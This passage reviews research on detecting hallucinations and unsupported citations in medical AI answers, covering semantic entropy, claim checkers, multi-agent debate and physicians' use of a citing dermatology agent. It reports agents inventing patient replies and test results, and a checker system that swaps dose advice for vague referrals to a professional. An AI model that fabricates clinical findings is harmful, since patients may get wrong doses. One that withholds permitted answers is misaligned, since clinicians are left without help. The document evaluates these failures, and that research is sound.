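*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activity to study citations that fail to support their claims in long answers on general subjects. The paper distinguishes the model's attention parts, which draw information from the text it is processing, from its feed-forward parts, which the paper associates with recalling what the model learned in training. Earlier work blamed bad citations on too much reliance on memory. *FACTUM* instead describes a failure of coordination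 between reading and recall that changes with the size of the model, and proposes four scores to detect it. Calculating these scores requires access to the model's internal activity, which hospitals don't have for most commercial products.

A hospital can run a simpler test by giving the agent a copy of the label with an altered dose. If the answer stays the same, the agent is probably writing from memory. If the answer changes, the agent is using the document, so an outdated document can mislead it, as happened to GPT-5.5 in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment. The citation would then at least show where the wrong answer came from.

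## How can hallucinations be detected automatically?

Few clinicians have time to open a source for every claim, so developers use software to pick out the claims that most need checking. One approach is to ask the model the same question several times and look for disagreement among its answers. The other is to compare each claim with evidence.

### Asking the same question ten times

A model picks its words partly at random. If it has learned a fact well, its answers should keep the same meaning each time it is asked, but if it is guessing, the meaning may change. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model that sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D). They call such arbitrary errors confabulations.

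Comparing the wording alone would not work, because "5 mg twice daily" and "one 5 mg tablet every morning and evening" mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues' method therefore compares meanings:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither can be true without the other. A language model or an entailment model makes this judgement.
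3. Calculate the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread across the groups.

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the groups. The standard version calculates P(c) from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group and performs about as well. It also works with commercial models whose word probabilities aren't available.

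Suppose an agent answers the apixaban question ten times and gives 5 mg seven times and 2.5 mg three times. The entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), or 0.61 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give 2.30 nats, and ten identical ones would give zero.

The system then warns the reader, or abstains, when the entropy exceeds a threshold. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3 for questions about medical images, using base-10 logarithms. On that scale, the apixaban answer's 7–3 split scores 0.27, so it would pass even the stricter threshold, although three samples in ten recommended half the right dose. Thresholds need to be lower for questions with only two plausible answers.

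Researchers usually score these methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording. The models, such as Llama 2, are now old and were given no documents to consult.

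Longer answers take more computation to check. Farquhar and colleagues split them into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to each question. Even with one question per claim, checking a 20-claim answer would require 60 extra answers.

### Medical tests of semantic entropy

In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 1,670 questions from UK specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology. GPT-4o answered each question ten times and got about half of them right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, while perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's wording is, had an AUROC of 0.62. On 105 questions that specialists graded by hand, the figures were 0.97 and 0.57.

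The 0.97 comes from a small sample, and the grouping by meaning was fully correct for only 30% of questions. An earlier version of the paper, *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), breaks the results down by the number of groups. Judging by its percentages, all ten answers agreed on 21 of the 105 questions, and specialists accepted 19 of those 21 answers. When the answers fell into two groups, specialists accepted only about one in ten. An agent that answered only when all ten samples agreed would have been right on about 90% of the questions it answered, but it would have declined to answer 80% of all questions.

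Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared several uncertainty measures on 1,810 questions from 11 specialties, using ten open models. Semantic entropy did best overall. A model can rank its answers well by uncertainty and still be badly calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives 80% confidence are not right 80% of the time. The small Llama 3.2 3B ranked its answers best but was among the worst calibrated. Reliability also varied by specialty and type of question, so an uncertainty threshold that works in cardiology may be wrong in paediatrics.

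Measures that need only one answer take less computation. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the probability that GPT-4o assigned to its response separated right from wrong exam answers with an AUROC of 0.87. Written diagnoses are harder to check, and a score based on perplexity reached only 0.67 in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*.

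*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) gives one reason why a wrong answer can receive a high confidence score. A model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it wrote in five tokens. It gave the first token, "Ant", a very low probability, but the rest were easy to predict once "Ant" was written. The average probability was therefore high, and the diagnosis received a confidence score of 0.754.

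### When all the answers agree and are wrong

If all ten samples recommend 2.5 mg for the apixaban patient, the entropy is zero and the system gives no warning. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which detects arbitrary errors, misses errors that a model repeats consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training text.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* explains that agreement among a model's answers can mislead in medicine because it shows which answer is most probable under the model. That answer can differ from what is most likely in the patient, especially when a rare disease resembles a common one. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of just 0.58 on general questions about common misconceptions.

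Retrieval can make hallucinations harder to detect by comparing sampled answers. Ahmed and colleagues found that a single outdated document overturned most of GPT-5.5's correct medical answers. If an agent retrieves that document once and then samples ten answers from it, all ten may repeat the outdated advice. Running the search again for each sample would help only if the searches returned different documents.

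Missing information causes a similar problem. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on 500 medical questions and found that their accuracy fell as the clinical information became less certain, but their confidence did not fall to match. A model that isn't given the apixaban patient's weight might therefore recommend 5 mg as confidently as one that is.

A classifier trained on the model's internal activity can catch some consistent errors. In *The Confidence Manifold*, such classifiers scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on the same misconception questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines such a classifier with semantic entropy in a single risk score. But these classifiers need labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and a similar one did worse in Farquhar and colleagues' tests when the questions differed from its training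 data.

### Checking claims against the patient's record

Comparing claims with evidence can expose an error even if the model repeats it every time. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system that checks text about a patient against that patient's record:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits the text into claims and the record into short facts.
2. For each claim, the system searches the record by words and by meaning, re-ranks the results and keeps up to 50 facts.
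3. The same language model labels the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and explains why.

In one example, an AI-written summary stated that a man with an infected bile duct "was intubated due to worsening septic shock". According to the nursing notes, staff had intubated him for a procedure, so VeriFact marked the claim as not supported. Both the intubation and the septic shock were real, so a reader could easily miss that the stated cause was wrong.

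Splitting the text into separate claims can introduce new errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had not found. The model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, an area that test can't examine. Checking whole sentences avoids this problem, but one sentence may contain both a true claim and a false one.

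For the apixaban answer, VeriFact could confirm the creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL but not the dosing rule, which is in the drug label rather than the record. Like other checks against the record, it also misses charting errors and omissions.

### Entailment models, small verifiers and LLM judges

The judging step can use a small entailment model, a language model trained to verify claims, or a large general model. Entailment models usually need the least computing power, but the one that Wang and colleagues tested on medical citations agreed with doctors much less than general language models did. Farquhar and colleagues tried both kinds for grouping answers and chose GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with people's.

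*Med-V1* trained two small models, each with 3 billion parameters, to rate how far an abstract supports a claim, from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement), and to explain the rating. To create the training data, GPT-4o mini wrote claims from a million PubMed abstracts, a search matched each claim with other abstracts, and a panel of three language models judged the pairs. The two small models learned from 1.5 million of these judgements.

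| Judge | Average accuracy on five biomedical tests |
|---|---|
| Small models before this training | 51.1% and 51.5% |
| Med-V1 (two versions) | 72.8% and 73.2% |
| Large models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 71.7% to 73.6% |

On these tests, a hospital would gain almost no accuracy by paying for a much larger model. The researchers compare Med-V1 with earlier, more specialised classifiers only in general terms, because the tests differed.

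Faulty labels may partly explain why all the good models score about 73%. Two annotators reviewed 100 errors by each version of Med-V1 and found that about 70% were not real mistakes. In most of these cases the model's verdict was also acceptable, and in a few the claim itself was unclear. But the annotators reviewed only errors, and some answers counted as correct may match faulty labels, so the true accuracy is uncertain.

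A judge model that is inexpensive to run makes large audits practical. The researchers used Med-V1 to check references that GPT-5 wrote from memory in answers to 40 medical questions. When GPT-5 was told to cite only PubMed identifiers, every identifier it gave belonged to a real article, but 85.7% of those articles did not support the claim. With five ordinary reference styles, 45% to 53% of the references that matched a real article did not support the claim.

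### Reading the full paper only when necessary

Med-V1 takes only titles and abstracts as input, so it can't confirm details that appear only in the body of a paper. Checking every paper in full would be slow and expensive. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which a language model first compares the claim with the abstract. If the abstract neither supports nor contradicts the claim, the system looks for the full paper, selects up to two long passages and checks the claim against them.

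The system settled 67% of claims from the abstract alone. Its F1 score was 86.7, 4.5 points higher than the best judge using only abstracts. The test set had just 91 claims, so the gain amounts to about four of them. The contradictory claims may also be easier to spot than a subtly wrong dose, because GPT-3.5 produced them by negating true ones.

This two-stage design works only if the first judge correctly identifies claims that the abstract can't settle. When claims lacked enough evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still marked 34% of them as supported, so the second stage would never check them against the full paper. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake, treating 33% of supported claims as unresolved. That is safer in the first stage, because it only leads to unnecessary checks of the full text.

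Automatic detection is also limited by access to the cited papers. Sadeghi and colleagues retrieved abstracts for 95% of the cited papers but full texts for only 81%. If the system can't retrieve a paper, it should report the claim as unverified, not false.

### A detector with seven checkers

Comparing a response with one source may miss hallucinations that are faulty inferences or unsafe advice. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector with separate checkers for medical facts, citations, logic, context, safety, instructions and other errors. A coordinating model always runs the fact and safety checkers, calls the others as needed, and combines their findings into a verdict on the whole response.

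The researchers tested the detector on 260 cases, about half of them hallucinations. It caught 83.2% of the hallucinations, and 79.8% of its warnings were correct. The hallucination cases used prompts that had reliably caused errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the sound responses were physician-vetted model answers from HealthBench. The detector may therefore have benefited from differences in subject or style that would not exist between good and bad answers from a single agent.

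Running the hallucination test costs US$10 to $15. If that covers one model's answers to the 131 difficult prompts, each check costs roughly 10 cents. This is affordable for an audit but could become expensive for a service that answers millions of questions.

False answers are harder to detect when they closely resemble the truth. MedHallu, a benchmark that Pandit and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether models can detect deliberately plausible false answers, using 10,000 question–answer pairs based on PubMedQA. In the original results, the best model had an F1 score of only 0.625 on the hardest cases. The models tested are now dated, so newer ones may do better.

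### Doctors disagree about errors too

Researchers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with doctors' verdicts, but doctors don't always agree. For VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians per statement. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per label.

| Statements from AI-written summaries | Clinicians with one another | VeriFact with the clinicians' consensus |
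|---|---|---|
| Split into single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Left as sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. However, the comparison favours VeriFact because it was compared with a consensus, which removes much of the random error in individual labels. A fairer test would compare both VeriFact and a clinician who did not contribute to the consensus with that same consensus.

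The clinicians agreed far less about errors. Among statements that at least one clinician marked "not supported", agreement was 31% to 34%. This is partly because the selection excludes every statement that all three clinicians accepted, but the remaining statements are the ones that matter most for a detector. VeriFact also often confused claims that conflict with the record with claims that the record doesn't mention. A clinician should correct the first kind, while the second may be new information from the patient.

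Annotators showed similar disagreement over published evidence. Three annotators with biomedical training rated 100 claims for *Med-V1* on its five-point scale, and individually matched the agreed final label for 54, 57 and 69 claims. With three categories (support, neutral and contradiction), they matched it for 73 to 78 claims.

A judge that works well on one task may fail on another. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-based and Claude-based judges agreed closely with each other about privacy breaches (kappa 0.91) and about whether answers met physicians' criteria (0.84). For hallucinations, agreement with physicians' labels was only 0.64 for the GPT detector and 0.37 for the Claude detector. A hospital therefore needs to validate a judge on the kind of error the judge is meant to find.

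### Why most warnings can be false alarms

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, 30 of them false, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of false claims) and a specificity of 95% (it does not flag 95% of true claims). The detector flags 27 of the 30 false claims, but it also flags 5% of the 970 true ones, or about 49, so only 27 of its about 76 warnings (36%) are correct.

The same arithmetic shows which improvements help most. The last row uses Pan and colleagues' detector, whose published results imply a specificity of about 80%. In that row, each of the 1,000 items is a whole response.

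| Detector | False items caught | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 27 | 49 | 36% |
| 100% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 30 | 49 | 38% |
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 27 | 10 | 74% |
| Seven checkers (83%, about 80%) | 25 | 194 | 11% |

In Pan and colleagues' test of their detector, about 80% of its warnings were right because half the cases were hallucinations. In ordinary use, where hallucinations should be much rarer, most of its warnings could be wrong. Catching every hallucination would then barely change the share of warnings that are right, but cutting false alarms could double it.

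In an audit of clinical guidelines, Med-V1 flagged about 5% of the citations as contradicted by their source. Annotators reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32 as misattributions. One guideline stated that leg exercises before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit. Many of the other flags were model errors, poorly worded claims or cases where the abstract didn't contain enough information.

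An imperfect detector can still give a good estimate of the overall error rate. Pan and colleagues use the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the 1,000-claim example, the detector flags 7.55% of claims, so the formula gives a corrected rate of (0.0755 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 3%. The correction can also raise a rate. Pan and colleagues' rates for commercial and open models average about 67%, but their overall figure is 74%, probably because of the correction. The correction can't identify which flagged claims are false, and it depends on the detector being as accurate in use as it was in testing.

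### Abstaining without withholding most answers

An agent could decline to answer whenever the detector flags a claim, but it would then withhold most answers. At 20 claims per answer, the 1,000 claims make up 50 answers, with an average of about one false alarm each. If claims are flagged independently of one another, 79% of answers would contain at least one flagged claim. Removing only the flagged claims would preserve more of each answer, but it could delete a true and important warning about a drug interaction.

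Showing clinicians every warning risks alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after too many false ones. If this led clinicians to check only half the warnings, they would find about 13 or 14 of the 30 false claims, even though the detector had caught 27. The warnings are still informative, because a flagged claim has a 36% chance of being false, compared with about 0.3% for an unflagged one.

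Developers can reserve alerts for claims that could cause serious harm, such as doses and contraindications, and log the rest for later review. They can also check flagged claims again before anyone sees them. If a second detector were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, 91% of the claims flagged by both detectors would be false, but the system would miss about six false claims instead of three.

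Two language models are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes, which also limits what teams of checking agents can achieve. A second check of a different kind is more likely to catch what the first one missed. Looking up a PubMed identifier is one such check, and Shin and colleagues' reference verifier rarely flagged sound references. For apixaban, a program could read the patient's age, weight and creatinine from the record, count how many of the label's dose-reduction criteria apply, and flag any answer whose dose differs from the label's.

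## Do several agents checking each other hallucinate less?

Some medical systems give a question to several agents, which act as different specialists, criticise one another's drafts or vote. This often improves the final answer. Its effect on hallucination depends mainly on the model behind the agents, and probably also on whether the checking agent has evidence the writing agent lacked.

### The case for and against teams

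A team of agents should help if its members make different mistakes. If three agents each get the apixaban dose wrong 10% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A critic agent may also detect that a draft applied one criterion instead of two, even if the same model would sometimes make that mistake when writing.

Developers often run every agent on the same model, so a gap in its knowledge affects all of them. If each agent gets 10% of questions wrong, all of them get the same 8% wrong, and their other mistakes are independent, a majority vote is still wrong about 8.1% of the time, which is little better than one agent. Voting on the final answer also doesn't remove false statements from the reasoning.

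Teams of agents also use more computing than a single agent, which can improve answers by itself. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team the same budget of reasoning tokens to answer general questions that require combining several facts. The single agent did as well as the teams or better, unless something impaired its use of the context.

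### False consensus

Agents can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. Each attributes the effect to a different mechanism, and at most one of these explanations can be right.

In the main experiment, three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered medical questions, read one another's answers and then answered again. On the harder set of 499 questions, agents that chose the same answer contradicted each other in 14.4% of matched reasoning steps before the debate and 5.4% after it. But their reasoning became slightly less similar, falling from 0.801 to 0.769 on a scale where 1 means identical, so they did not converge on a shared explanation.

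The fall in contradictions is uncertain, because 14.2% of the questions had no majority answer after the debate and dropped out of the analysis. If they all counted as full contradictions, the contradiction rate after debate would be higher than among agents that never communicated. The loss of similarity is more robust, but similar wording doesn't show that the reasoning is correct.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used an automated auditor on 14,400 cases to examine failures in six team designs. Unsupported observations appeared in 16.63% of cases and often persisted into later steps. In one pathology case, an agent mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp, and the discussion built on that error. Agents repeated their initial views instead of rechecking the evidence in 98.42% of cases. In 28.76%, the final answer gave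 undue weight to an agent's assigned role, and in 5.11%, a wrong consensus overruled a correct minority.

These rates are approximate, since medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 auditor warnings they reviewed. But they show why a unanimous team can mislead a clinician, because three agents that repeat the same misreading provide no more evidence than one.

### One agent against three kinds of team

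Jang and colleagues measured hallucination in the reasoning as well as performance on the task. They compared a single agent with three teams:

- **Panel:** a diagnostician, a pharmacist and a fact-checker answer separately. A moderator keeps only conclusions that at least two of them support.
- **Debate:** three agents revise their answers over two rounds after reading one another's, and another agent combines the results.
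- **Hierarchy:** three agents write drafts, three more write improved answers based on those drafts, and a final agent combines them.

Every agent in a team ran on the same model, and none could search. The researchers tested four models on three tasks, with 200 items each: answering exam questions, answering questions about discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in discharge summaries. A language model split each system's reasoning into claims and checked them against the supplied documents. For exam questions, it also searched medical textbooks and a clinical reference.

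The teams did better than the single agent on the task in 23 of 36 comparisons. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, for example, answered up to 89.5% of exam questions correctly in a team and 87.5% alone. Hallucination changed measurably in only 12 of the 36, falling in four and rising in eight. All four decreases were for GPT-5.4-mini, and the increases were spread over the other three models.

About two of the 36 comparisons would appear significant by chance, so 12 is more than chance would explain. The comparisons aren't fully independent, though, because all three teams are compared with the same single-agent run. The judge is also imperfect. It agreed with the human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but the two annotators gave the same label to only 64% of the factual claims they checked.

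A team can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. With DeepSeek, the panel lowered the share of claims in answers to exam questions that a reference contradicted, from 5.6% to 4.9%, but raised the share that no reference could confirm or refute, from 14.7% to 17.4%.

### Why the model mattered more than the team

On exam questions, 15.3% of GPT-5.4-mini's claims were hallucinations when it worked alone, compared with 29.7% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. No team design changed either model's hallucination rate by more than about five percentage points. Increasing the teams from three agents to seven made almost no difference.

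Changing the model that does the last step had a much larger effect. Jang and colleagues kept the hierarchy's drafts and revisions but had a different model combine them. For exam questions, the table shows the percentage of claims that a reference contradicted.

| Model that wrote the drafts | Final agent: GPT-5.4-mini | Final agent: Qwen3-32B | Final agent: Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
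| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.4% | 11.1% | 14.8% |

The rate stayed low whenever GPT-5.4-mini wrote the drafts or the final answer. But GPT-5.4-mini working alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the six Llama agents that ran before it added running costs without making its reasoning more accurate.

In all three team designs, a model revises text written by copies of itself, so the researchers tested how well each model corrects its own errors. Whenever the judge had flagged claims in a single agent's reasoning, they gave the model the same item again with a list of those claims. For contradicted claims on exam questions, the list included the passage that refuted them. The table compares, in percentage points, the effect of this feedback with the average effect of working in a team.

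| Model | Change in hallucination in a team | Change after seeing its errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +1.7 | +0.3 |

(The second column leaves out self-contradictions, which were rare and did not change measurably.)

The models are in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This fits the idea that teams help models that can use criticism, but doesn't prove it, partly because a real team must find the errors itself. DeepSeek corrected many errors once it saw them, but its teams did not hallucinate less on average.

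The feedback test may also overstate how well models correct themselves. Only items with flagged claims were rerun, and some of those would have improved on a second attempt without feedback. A model could also lower its rate by dropping a flagged claim without replacing it, since the study did not measure omissions. Llama did not improve even with both advantages.

### Invented findings in simulated consultations

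An agent that interviews a patient can also invent the evidence it reasons from. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) tested OpenManus, an open-source agent system, running on Meta's Llama 4. The agent questioned 214 simulated patients, could request test results, and had to give a diagnosis. The researchers read its reasoning and counted how often it assumed a patient's reply and how often it made up the result of a test it hadn't requested.

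A second Llama 4 step filtered the agent's messages to the patient. A fabrication counted as blocked if the message did not treat it as established fact.

| Version of OpenManus | Inventions | Not blocked | Patients affected | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 728 | 196 | 149 | 48.1% |
| With instructions for a physician's assistant | 512 | 113 | 93 | 56.5% |
| Also encouraged to use tools | 461 | 94 | 77 | 60.3% |

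The original version made something up about once every two exchanges with a patient. Most of the improvement came from the new instructions, which included examples meant to discourage invention. Encouraging the agent to use tools helped less, although the original could already search the web. Llama 4 without the agent system diagnosed 51.4% of patients correctly, and the best version of the system was not significantly better, though it used almost 12 times as many tokens.

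An invented finding early in a consultation can do more harm than one in a single answer, because later steps depend on it. Suppose an agent asks for the apixaban patient's weight but assumes 58 kg without waiting for the reply. With a creatinine of 1.6, the patient seems to meet two criteria, so the agent correctly applies the label's rule and recommends 2.5 mg. A checker that reviews the rule and the logic will find no mistake. The agent has no reason to ask about weight again, and its final answer may not mention the figure. In a single answer, the false weight would more likely appear next to the dose, where a clinician could notice it.

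The benchmark doesn't show how often this happens. It counted a patient as affected if the agent treated any invented detail as fact, whether or not that changed the diagnosis. Diagnoses were not significantly less accurate for affected patients. Liu and colleagues suggest that the invented details may have prompted the agent to gather more information. Some guesses may also have matched the correct diagnosis. Even with the right diagnosis, a real patient could still receive the wrong dose because of an invented weight.

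### Does a separate checker help?

Some systems use a separate checker instead of a panel or a debate. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) scores answers meant for patients before releasing them. *CuraView* checks discharge summaries against the patient's record. *Trust but Verify* (Osama, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) describes an "adversarial auditor" that tries to show that a recommended drug is unsafe.

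| System | What the checker uses | Did the author lack this evidence? | Was computing equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CareGuardAI | A small model's own knowledge | No, the checker retrieves nothing | No, the baseline is a single call to GPT-4o mini |
| CuraView | A graph of facts from the patient's record | No, the agent that planted the errors had the record too | No, the study did not match it |
| Trust but Verify | A web search for bans and withdrawals | Yes | No, the system gets up to three retries and the baseline gets one attempt |

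In CareGuardAI, one model classifies the question and gives GPT-4o mini instructions, such as not to diagnose or prescribe. Two checkers, both running on Llama 3.1 8B, then rate the answer's clinical risk and hallucination risk from 1 to 5. The system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower, and otherwise revises or blocks it. On 200 questions from MedHallu, 99.5% of its answers met this standard, compared with 60% for GPT-4o mini alone.

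This is weak evidence of fewer hallucinations, because the same scores decide which answers to release and measure the system's success. The hallucination checker had an AUROC of only 0.77 and tended to miss plausible-sounding errors. The system revised 0.5% of answers, so most of the gain probably came from the initial instructions. Those instructions favour vague answers. When a parent asked what to give a child with a fever, the system replaced a draft containing doses with advice to consult a professional. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system can be too cautious with low-risk questions.

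*CuraView* tests detection rather than correction. One agent planted errors in discharge summaries, and another looked for them using a graph of the patient's record. The detector caught 90.9% of the planted contradictions, and 76.5% of the contradictions it flagged were real. Its F1 score was 0.831, compared with 0.639 and 0.631 for two methods that searched the same record without a graph.

Those two methods used a different model, Qwen3-Plus, and their scores covered more than contradictions. When *CuraView* used Qwen3-Plus and also counted unsupported statements, it scored 0.658, so the graph may have added very little. The winning detector was also trained on errors planted by the same agent, which gives it an advantage it would not have with real hospital errors.

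Only *Trust but Verify* gave its auditor evidence that the answering agent lacked, by letting the auditor search the web. The same model wrote and audited each answer. The test used 103 multiple-choice questions whose original correct answer was a drug that regulators had since banned, withdrawn or given their strongest warning. If the auditor rejected a drug, the answering agent had to choose another or decline to answer. Across five models, the share of answers recommending the drug that regulators had acted against fell from 77–97% to 26–34%.

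The effect is large, but the test can't separate the benefit of auditing from the benefit of searching or trying again. It also has no questions where the expected drug is still considered safe, so a system that rejected every drug would get a perfect safety score. Including drugs with strong warnings makes this problem worse, because many of them are still in normal use. Apixaban, for example, has a boxed warning, partly about the risk of stopping it too early.

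Osama and colleagues also give a few examples of commercial chatbots recommending withdrawn drugs despite having web access. In one, ChatGPT-5.3 stated that the drug had been withdrawn but still recommended it. A separate audit might catch such a mistake even when the model writing the answer has found the right evidence. A test of this would need to give a single agent the same search results and number of attempts, and include questions where the usual drug is still the right choice.

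## Do citations help clinicians catch errors?

When automatic checks miss an error, the clinician reading the answer is often the last person who can stop it from reaching the patient. Citations should make errors easier to catch, because the clinician can check the answer against the source. In the most direct test so far, physicians answered more questions correctly after reading an AI system's answers and citations. But they often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

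### What checking an answer takes

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides verification into three checks: whether the source exists and contains what the answer attributes to it, whether the model interpreted it correctly, and whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the individual patient.

A clinician who opens the label cited in the apixaban answer and searches for "creatinine" will find 1.5 mg/dL among the criteria, matching the answer. If they stop there, the answer looks verified. To find the mistake, they must also notice that a patient has to meet two criteria. To settle on 5 mg, they need facts about the patient that aren't in the label, such as age, weight and other drugs.

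A link mainly helps clinicians find the cited passage faster. Ashoo thinks it takes longer to check whether the AI misinterpreted the evidence, because the reader must know that evidence well enough to notice an overlooked exclusion or an overstated result. Checking the conclusion takes longest, and a doctor who does it thoroughly has more or less worked out the answer without the AI. Relying on the model's explanation instead isn't safe, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

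### CORA, a dermatology agent with citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an agent called CORA and studied how physicians used its citations. One model plans the search, splits the question if necessary and retrieves 50 candidate passages by embedding similarity. If it judges the evidence insufficient, it searches for up to three rounds, as MedTrust-RAG does. A re-ranker keeps the best ten passages, and another model answers the question from these and lists the ones it used.

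The researchers first compared five models with and without CORA on two sets of questions. For multiple-choice exam questions, CORA searched 72 European guidelines and a textbook. For open questions based on case reports from 2025 or later, it searched 7,936 older case reports.

| Model that wrote the answer | Gain on exam questions (percentage points) | Gain on recent cases (percentage points) |
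|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.3 | +3.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +1.4 | +10.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | +1.8 | +9.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +3.9 | +18.0 |
| Gemma 3 | +8.6 | +22.7 |

GPT-5 gained the least from CORA, having already answered 92.7% of the exam questions correctly without it. This fits the evidence that retrieval helps strong models less. The larger gains on recent cases suggest that retrieval is more useful when a model can't have seen the case in training.

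The comparison includes only the questions for which CORA classified its evidence as sufficient, which were 45.5% of the exam questions and 43.8% of the cases. The results therefore don't show how well CORA would handle the rest.

### How 46 physicians used the citations

Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 of the exam questions. They first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer, written by Llama 4 Scout, and rated whether each cited passage contained enough information to support it. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. The researchers chose Llama over GPT-5 because a hospital can run Llama on its own computers.

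Across the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Physicians using CORA corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The published counts suggest that the improvement came from seeing CORA's answers, not simply from thinking about the questions again. All 110 corrections were on questions that CORA had answered correctly, and no physician switched to the right answer on the 44 occasions when both the physician and CORA were wrong. However, CORA's wrong answers may have discouraged physicians from finding the right ones. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much the citations contributed.

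Whether a citation seemed supportive was a useful clue to whether CORA was right. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was correct 92.9% of the time when most of them judged that at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The clue was much less helpful on the questions that CORA got wrong:

| Situation | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
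|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted the correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The groups in the bottom row are small, and their 95% confidence intervals run from 17% to 53% with apparent support and from 79% to 100% without it. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

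The study also doesn't show that the citations caused the difference, because the researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. Physicians rated the citations themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was unsure of their first choice might have found CORA's answer convincing, rated its sources generously and switched, but might have switched even without sources. The abstract's claim that citations "created an important asymmetry" is therefore stronger than the data can support.

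A source can be mistaken or outdated, so Chanda and colleagues go too far when they argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. The answer key for an old exam question can also be outdated, in which case a current guideline might support the answer marked wrong.

Physicians lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They passed up correct advice 61 times and abandoned a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. The counts imply that in the other six of the 23 reversals, CORA had agreed with the physician's original answer. If physicians had copied CORA every time, they would have been about 87.5% accurate, which is higher than they achieved with its help. But these totals give every question equal weight, and one wrong dose of an anticoagulant can do more harm than several missed improvements.

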